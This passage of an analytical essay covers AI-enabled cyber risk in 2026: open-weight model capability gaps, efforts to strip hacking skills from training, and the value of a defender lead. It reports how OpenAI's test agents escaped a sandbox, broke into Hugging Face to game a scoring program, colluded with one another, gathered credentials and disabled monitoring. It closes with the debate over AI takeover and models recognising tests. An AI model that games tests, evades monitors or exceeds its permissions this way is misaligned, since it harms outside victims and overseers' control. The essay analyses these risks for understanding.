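AISI says open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier. The older range comes from internal tests that AISI hasn't published, and the two ranges overlap, so the narrowing is less certain than the current estimate.

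An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched a closed model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought a big jump in ability in April. AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would make the same jump.

Part of the answer came in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers a model that Moonshot had released on 16 July, with its weights due by the 27th. These are the results, with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models for comparison:

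| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target program, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 did not take full control on any of the 41 tasks, which puts it well behind the leading models. But it finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten.

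The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Ordinary criminals can use Kimi K3's full capabilities, but they get closed models with the safeguards on. The closed models' advantage for those criminals is therefore smaller than their lead in scores, and an open model may already be more useful to them.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones, at list prices, at about $85 for either Claude Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro doesn't get as far, but someone who attacks in bulk may prefer 70 of its runs to one Opus run for about the same money.

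By September an open model had come close to the capabilities that had alarmed Anthropic in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that Zhipu's next model is strong at building complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview is, and has no meaningful safeguards against misuse. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others also found the model unusually capable. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The research group Epoch AI judges GLM-5.3 to be 6 to 7 months behind closed models, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That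 is at the long end of AISI's range, so the gap doesn't seem to have kept narrowing.

### Removing one ability from a general model

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 with its hacking ability intact. A month later, Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks.

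Moonshot had noticed that the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws rose steadily with this extra training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the rise to security material within its general training data and to security tasks among those the model practised. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then measured the effect on an in-house test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software:

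| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The extra training added 57 percentage points, and leaving out the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the released model fails on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%. But for an attacker with several flaws to choose from, a model that can exploit four out of five is nearly as useful as one that can exploit nine out of ten.

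Most of the ability probably survived because hacking shares so much with ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, work out why it crashes and test a repair already has much of what it needs to exploit the crash. Maier concludes that hacking ability came with broad coding data, but Moonshot had also been training the model on security tasks. A developer who removed such material from the earliest stage of training might achieve a larger reduction, though one company's comparison on its own test can't show how much larger. Even a thorough removal might not last, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

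Removing the security material kept Kimi K3.1 Pro from setting a record. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solves 85.7% of the same tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been the better tool for attackers with that material, but they could already download a model slightly stronger than the version Moonshot released.

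Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a real restraint, and few open-weight developers have published anything like it. But the limit depends on what Moonshot's competitors have released, so it rises as their models get better at hacking.

### What a few months are worth

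AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders. In December, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's hardened network in every test run. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one should be able to do the same between about March and June 2027, or sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded.

What the time is worth depends on how much gets patched before it runs out. Suppose that maintainers take two weeks to write a patch, the average Anthropic gave for serious open-source flaws, and that half of the organisations still exposed install it every 43 days, in line with Verizon's median. After $t$ days (for $t$ of at least 14), the share of organisations that are safe from a given flaw is

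$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-(t-14)/43}.$$

Defenders won't find every flaw on the first day, and they will have little time to patch those they find late in the lead. The right-hand column is therefore an average over all the flaws they find, assuming they find them at a steady rate throughout the lead.

| Defenders' lead | Safe from a flaw found on the first day | Average over all flaws found during the lead |
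|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 82% | 47% |
| 6 months | 93% | 61% |
| 7 months | 96% | 65% |
| 10 months | 99% | 75% |

On these assumptions, a lead of a few months is useful, and its fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 reduces the share protected by 10 to 14 percentage points. Faster patching can make up for a shorter lead. If the median patching time fell from 43 days to about 21, a four-month lead would protect 64% on average, almost as much as a seven-month lead does now. Governments can pursue faster patching without Zhipu's cooperation.

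The table is too optimistic because it is based on every flaw getting a patch and every organisation eventually installing it. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch in November.

Attackers can also learn about flaws from the patches that fix them. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker doing this doesn't need a model that can find unknown flaws, because the defenders have already found them. If defenders use a restricted model to produce many patches, attackers with a weaker open model can study each one. Firefox updates itself, so the delay is probably longer for software that doesn't.

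A better argument for valuing even a short lead is that it can prevent lasting damage. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, cites RAND research that found zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. A flaw that defenders fix during a four-month lead might otherwise have been useful to a spy agency for years. Tuncdogan expects the danger to be greatest in the transition, before defenders adopt the new tools as they once adopted the automated hacking tools of the 2000s. A delay that covers part of that transition can therefore help even if attackers catch up afterwards.

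All of this assumes that defenders have the model and attackers don't. Project Glasswing met that condition for its partners. The June suspension didn't, because it also took Mythos 5 away from the partners for two weeks or more. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale and Chinese developers kept working. Defenders could still install patches they already had, but they couldn't use Mythos 5 to look for more flaws.

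### Defenders on the wrong side of the restriction

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access in June without warning or contractual remedy. They see access to the best models as a growing part of national cyber defence and think the US has shown that it can withdraw that access within days. Most countries can't solve this by building their own frontier models, because the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the US and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them.

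Moonshot makes the related argument that open release helps people who audit old code that rarely gets a security review. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. A hospital abroad that can't get Mythos could also defend itself with open-weight models, with no risk that a foreign government would switch them off.

Defenders of restriction can reply that short interruptions do allies little harm for now. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the exposure as a future problem, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's patches, for example, has known flaws to fix before it needs Mythos to find new ones. The open models that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend as a fallback are also only months behind.

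Attackers can also fall back on open models. An open model good enough to protect a hospital that loses access to Mythos is probably good enough to attack a hospital that hasn't patched its software. Supporters of restriction therefore have to claim that the last few months of progress matter more to attackers than to defenders. That is plausible while attackers have the near-term advantage, but less so for software like Firefox, whose developers can find and fix flaws faster than outsiders can exploit them.

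The objection is much stronger against a ban by nationality than against restricted release in general. Nationality is a poor guide to what someone intends to do with a model. The June order shut out a British power company's security team, but it would have let an American criminal keep access if Anthropic had been able to distinguish American users from foreign ones. Vetting organisations individually, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing, avoids this problem where it is practical.

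Woodward and Rogoyski want governments such as Britain's to negotiate guarantees of access in advance. A guarantee limited to named organisations that both governments had vetted would pose little security risk to the US, and it would let those organisations keep working when a future order took effect. In June, the first exemption took two weeks and restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

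## The Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents

Rules about who may use a model can't prevent an attack that no user asked for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so there were no customers to vet.

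### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the filters that normally block hacking. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked other companies' systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

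| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which have also got into its own research systems |
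| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 actions by the agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed to relate to the test, as well as internal login details, a database and some of the company's code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or the software it distributes, though Dubach notes that this doesn't prove they lacked the access to do so. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports another victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

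Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using software in which language models separate real warnings from routine noise. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) says the agents spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and that serious alerts will now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the company's weekend response had been too slow. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected computers, replaced the exposed login details and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

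When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because the records were full of real attack commands. They used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face said this wasn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It is, however, a reason to vet defenders before they have an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack.

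Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face's public announcement (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the report contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them. In August, OpenAI wrote that it found out through its own alert on 19 July, while Stanciuc writes in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) that Hugging Face told OpenAI. Even by OpenAI's account, the alert came three days after the announcement, from which its staff could have learned what to look for.

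### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI (2026) at first described the agents as searching for the test's solutions. A later review by METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. The attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how an agent had reached its answer.

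OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which may have been impossible. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

OpenAI commissioned the review, gave the reviewers about 1,300 records of agents' activity and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The review therefore leaves out the warning signs in May and the six days between the end of the intrusion and OpenAI's alert, which matter most for judging the company's conduct.

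Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He also said the incident showed that defenders need broad access to AI, a view that suits a company built around open models. OpenAI called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July and a "warning shot" in August.

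### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Without a definition of lost control or the number of tests, readers can infer little from this figure about how often tests go wrong. The incidents could range from an agent opening a file it shouldn't have to the attack on Hugging Face.

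Some of the alleged incidents were serious. The complaint says that agents took data from Australian government websites and, in one case, gained control of the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. It also says that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which targets unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public about it. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, arguing that its practices endanger the public at large. Neither claim requires the court to decide what an AI agent intended.

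The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Counting every user the company allegedly misled would produce a far larger sum. The state's other requests may matter more. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

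Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents targeted a wiki, only after Reuters revealed it. That gives some support to the broader criticism that OpenAI has not been open, but a company can be slow to inform the public and still comply with a subpoena.

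OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. The company cites its technical report, the independent review, its warnings to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It says it will keep working with Bonta's office.

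A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued in September under the same competition law, alleging that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and doesn't seek damages. Its complaint cites a California law that prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls this case "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party to it.

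### An ordinary intrusion with no criminal behind it

Criminals directed most of the AI-enabled attacks of 2026, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack the test's software, and they attacked a real company instead. The incident was a loss of control only in the broad sense, because OpenAI regained control within days. The effect on Hugging Face was much the same as that of a criminal break-in.

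The intrusion gives people who reject extinction scenarios a reason to care about misaligned AI. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers when it can't pass a test is a security problem, whether or not its successors could threaten humanity. Until now, the argument from cyberattacks has mostly supported work against misuse. This case also supports research on getting agents to stop when a task is impossible and to stay within their permissions.

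Some remedies for misuse would not have prevented this intrusion. OpenAI had no criminal's account to ban, and releasing a model in stages doesn't help if the harm comes before release. The harm came from testing for dangerous abilities, which sceptics and safety researchers both support. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem when agents in its tests acted against real people and organisations. Developers and governments still need such tests, but running them requires isolating the agents and watching what they do.

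The case also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for defences at the target. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew about it. However, a hospital or a small business might not have noticed for weeks, and OpenAI could have protected every potential victim at once by stopping the agents.

### A sign of worse to come?

One reading of the intrusion is that stronger systems will cause worse losses of control. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the intrusion the first publicly known attack of its kind and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications.

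OpenAI's findings provide some support for this. During a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information without permission. In July, some abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. This resembles the power-seeking in many extinction scenarios. The California complaint also cites OpenAI's autumn disclosures that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise.

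But the agents pursued power on a small scale and rather badly. They got in one another's way, and they were trying to pass a test. Some refused to take part and called the intrusion unethical in their written reasoning. Others had doubts but went ahead after another agent told them to. This is more worrying because it means one badly behaved agent can lead others to misbehave.

More capable models aren't necessarily more inclined to misbehave, either. They didn't cheat more often in the UK institute's tests. But even at the same rate of cheating, each attempt can do more damage when the model is good enough to break into a company. Incidents could therefore get worse without models becoming more malicious.

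### Or a failure that OpenAI could have prevented?

The other reading is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly and should be held liable for the consequences, like a chemical company that lets a tank leak. This reading does not depend on a forecast about stronger systems. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

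There is good evidence that OpenAI was careless. It had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't use it on this test. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test it built afterwards, OpenAI found that giving agents the instructions and controls of its public products could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them. It also concedes that it should have responded sooner to the warning signs.

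These figures may make the problem look easier to fix than it is. OpenAI tested its monitoring on a past attack, after improving it with that attack in mind, and future agents may misbehave in ways it doesn't detect. OpenAI had also tested the environment that failed in July, so testing doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will work. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. If it cut attempted break-ins from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a developer that did a million runs would still face about ten.

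If OpenAI is right that every major lab has the same problem, one company's carelessness does not fully explain it, though the whole industry could be careless. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

California's position doesn't fully fit either reading. In its complaint, the state treats the July attack as an avoidable failure, but also warns that a future loss of control could endanger anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. That could happen without superintelligence if developers keep testing stronger models with inadequate safeguards.

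### What each reading predicts

If the intrusion was mainly an engineering failure, serious incidents should become rare at companies that isolate their tests and monitor their agents, even as models improve. Staff should catch the remaining incidents early. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Most incidents should occur at developers that skip such precautions, and court orders or damages should persuade more of these developers to adopt them.

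If losses of control get worse as AI systems get stronger, even careful companies would probably have serious incidents. Agents would probably get better at avoiding or disabling the software used to monitor them, and the worst incidents would probably do more damage from year to year. Lawsuits might still make developers more careful, but they wouldn't be enough if nobody knew how to control the next model.

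The number of incidents alone can't settle this, because it also rises when developers run more tests or disclose more incidents. Researchers would need to know how many incidents occur per million hours of agent activity, how serious they are and which safeguards were in place. California's demand for OpenAI's full list of incidents is therefore useful for research as well as for the lawsuit.

OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold in August while the company tested new controls. If agents from that run break into outside systems while all the controls are working, the engineering explanation will look much weaker. A year with no reported break-ins would support that explanation, but only if outsiders could check that OpenAI was reporting every break-in.

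## How the evidence compares with that for extinction scenarios

The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence about cyber risk and, more weakly, about extinction scenarios. Most other evidence concerns only one of them, and the two bodies of evidence differ greatly.

| Question | AI-enabled cyberattacks | Extinction scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Are there incidents on record? | Yes, with real victims and some known losses | No takeovers, but agents have deceived people and broken into companies |
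| Can researchers measure the ability? | Yes, until models solve every test | They can measure some of the abilities, but not a model's aims |
| Is there a base rate? | Yes, though it mixes AI with other causes | No |
| What would count against the claim? | Attacks and losses that stay flat as attackers get better models | Very capable systems that people reliably keep under control |
| How large could the harm be? | Billions of dollars from one attack, and possibly many deaths if it hits infrastructure | The death of everyone |

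### From thought experiments to incidents

The case for extinction scenarios began with conceptual arguments, most of which rely on two theses summarised in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system needn't share human goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather power and avoid being switched off. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

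These arguments explain how a catastrophe could happen without malice, but they don't show how likely it is. Even if a system could have almost any goal, developers don't pick goals at random. Experiments are needed to find out which goals training produces and how single-mindedly a system pursues them.

Some experimental results are worrying. Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI studies what he calls "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. He says in BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* that alignment "is not solved". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude lied to a person who stood in the way of its task and tried to hide what it had done.

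The evidence also now includes an incident outside the laboratory. In July 2025, about 50 experts met in Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), the participants knew of AI systems circumventing safeguards only in controlled experiments. A year after the meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

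These incidents support the claim that developers can't fully control their agents. They are much weaker evidence for extinction scenarios, which also require that such behaviour grow into a lasting bid for power, that people fail to stop it, and that nearly everyone dies as a result.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Cyber tests measure whether a model can take over a network, and a model can't fake a success it isn't capable of. Good behaviour in a test of a model's aims is harder to interpret than success in most cyber tests, because the model may have good aims or may have recognised the test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

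Good behaviour is some evidence of good aims. Suppose a model with good aims passes a test 95% of the time and a model with bad aims passes 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has good aims by almost five. But if the model with bad aims can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass hardly changes the odds. To learn about a model's aims, researchers therefore need tests it can't recognise or methods for looking inside it.

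### Christiano's warning and an opposing forecast

Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than predicting extinction.

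He gave shorter-term figures in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence built within the year would have a more than 30% chance of taking over before the year ended.

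Christiano was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board. His warning is harder to dismiss as a fixed belief because he has changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the change partly to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence that AI is advancing quickly, but they are little evidence of whether people can control it.

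Other forecasters give far lower numbers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In September the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains. The rows below give Christiano's own estimate and the median for each group:

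| Forecaster | Event | Within a year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Not asked | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | Same | Not asked | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | Same | Not asked | 1% | 5% | 10% |
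| Four AI models | Same | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The estimates cover different events, but this explains only a little of the gap between them. A takeover that killed few people wouldn't count as a catastrophe in the survey. If half of all takeovers killed more than 10% of people, Christiano's estimate for the next year would still imply a 5% chance of such a catastrophe, 500 times the AI models' figure.

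The experts may also have expected AI to advance too slowly. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The expert survey also closed a month before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't explain most of the disagreement, though, because the experts also made a forecast that assumed rapid progress. In that scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, and the median expert still put the chance of catastrophe by then at 1%. Christiano and the median expert seem to disagree mainly about whether people could control such systems.

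Past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe superforecasters or subject experts. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Nobody has a record of predicting what happens when AI surpasses people at nearly everything, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this problem for all expert surveys on the subject. Answers also depend on wording. In one survey, AI researchers' median date for very advanced AI moved by more than 69 years depending on how the question described that AI.

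Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher estimates than the 2026 panel, but over an indefinite period. In 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% on a similar question among people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so a survey's result depends heavily on who takes part.

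Individual experts' estimates are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from about 10% to 99.9% and points out that many of them come with no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction or only a permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, once put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, but added that such numbers are "all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

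### A base rate for cybercrime

Forecasts of cybercrime can start from past losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how these losses would grow:

| AI progress to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
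| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The base rate makes these forecasts easier to check than Christiano's, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, more than the experts expect even with rapid AI progress. So a rise to $70 billion would fit both the forecast for rapid progress and a slowdown in a trend that began before AI agents could hack. Many of the experts also expected fraud, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to drive the losses, and better safeguards against hacking would prevent little of it.

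### In what sense extinction is speculative

Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment speculative because, as with the asteroid YR4, research could settle whether the risk is real. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI risk is in the same category as nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI and on what adversaries do.

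Each description fits part of the problem. Researchers could find out whether a given way of training produces systems with hidden aims, much as astronomers measured the asteroid's path. Predicting whether a company under pressure would deploy such a system anyway is more like predicting whether a government will start a war.

A speculative risk can still be real. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion before July 1945, and a forecast based only on past explosions would have ruled one out. Physicists still had good reason to expect an atomic bomb to work, because they had measured how uranium atoms split and had already run a controlled chain reaction. Researchers have no comparable theory that predicts from measurements when an AI system will escape human control. The lack of such a theory is a reason for more research, and it counts against confident predictions in either direction.

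A clean historical record is also less reassuring for extinction than for most risks, because people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived, however large the danger was. But this doesn't explain the lack of smaller precedents. If AI systems tend to seize power, people should see failed or partial attempts before a successful one, unless the first system to try is already strong enough to succeed.

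Christiano's forecast has a deadline, but three years without a takeover would be only modest evidence against it. Suppose developers go at full speed, and one person gives a takeover a 50% chance while another gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, the second person's view becomes about twice as likely relative to the first's. Researchers would learn more if methods for finding hidden aims kept working on increasingly capable models, or if very capable agents worked for years in many companies without escaping. The claim that cyber risk is growing is easier to test because researchers can study attacks that happen every day instead of waiting for a single event.

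### Cyberattack as a step towards catastrophe

Hacking comes early in Christiano's account of how an AI takeover might happen. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the account as a much larger version of the Hugging Face intrusion. A group of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over internet-dependent systems and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano also expects that such a system could recruit human allies and spread confusion about who was responsible, making it hard for governments to respond.

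Ordinary hackers could unintentionally make an AI takeover more likely. If a rival stole a company's models or research, the company would find it harder to slow down for safety, because the rival could overtake it. In the interview with Patel, Christiano argued that AI companies' security is too weak to prevent such theft. Even someone who thinks a takeover unlikely has reason to want these companies to have better security.

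AI-enabled attacks by people are much less likely to cause extinction. Criminals need working banks and victims who can pay. As losses from attacks grow, companies and governments have more reason to spend on defence, and trillions of dollars at stake would justify a great deal of spending. An attack 100 times as costly as NotPetya would do $1 trillion of damage, less than 1% of the world's yearly output.

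States can aim for destruction instead of profit, but they usually have reasons to hold back. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, notes that the United States wouldn't necessarily limit its response to cyberspace. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use up the best weapons on everything at once. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, is more worried and thinks AI tools will become powerful enough to "paralyze a country".

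Several of the former officials thought accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Nakasone described a state that has broken into food or water systems and then loses control of its own AI agent, which causes an outage nobody ordered. Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a similar argument in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. Unlike a robot weapon, which soon runs out of fuel or ammunition if it escapes control, software can copy itself. Governments would probably build military agents to attack power, fuel and water supplies because threatening these gives them leverage over other countries. Competition may also lead them to deploy the agents before testing them fully.

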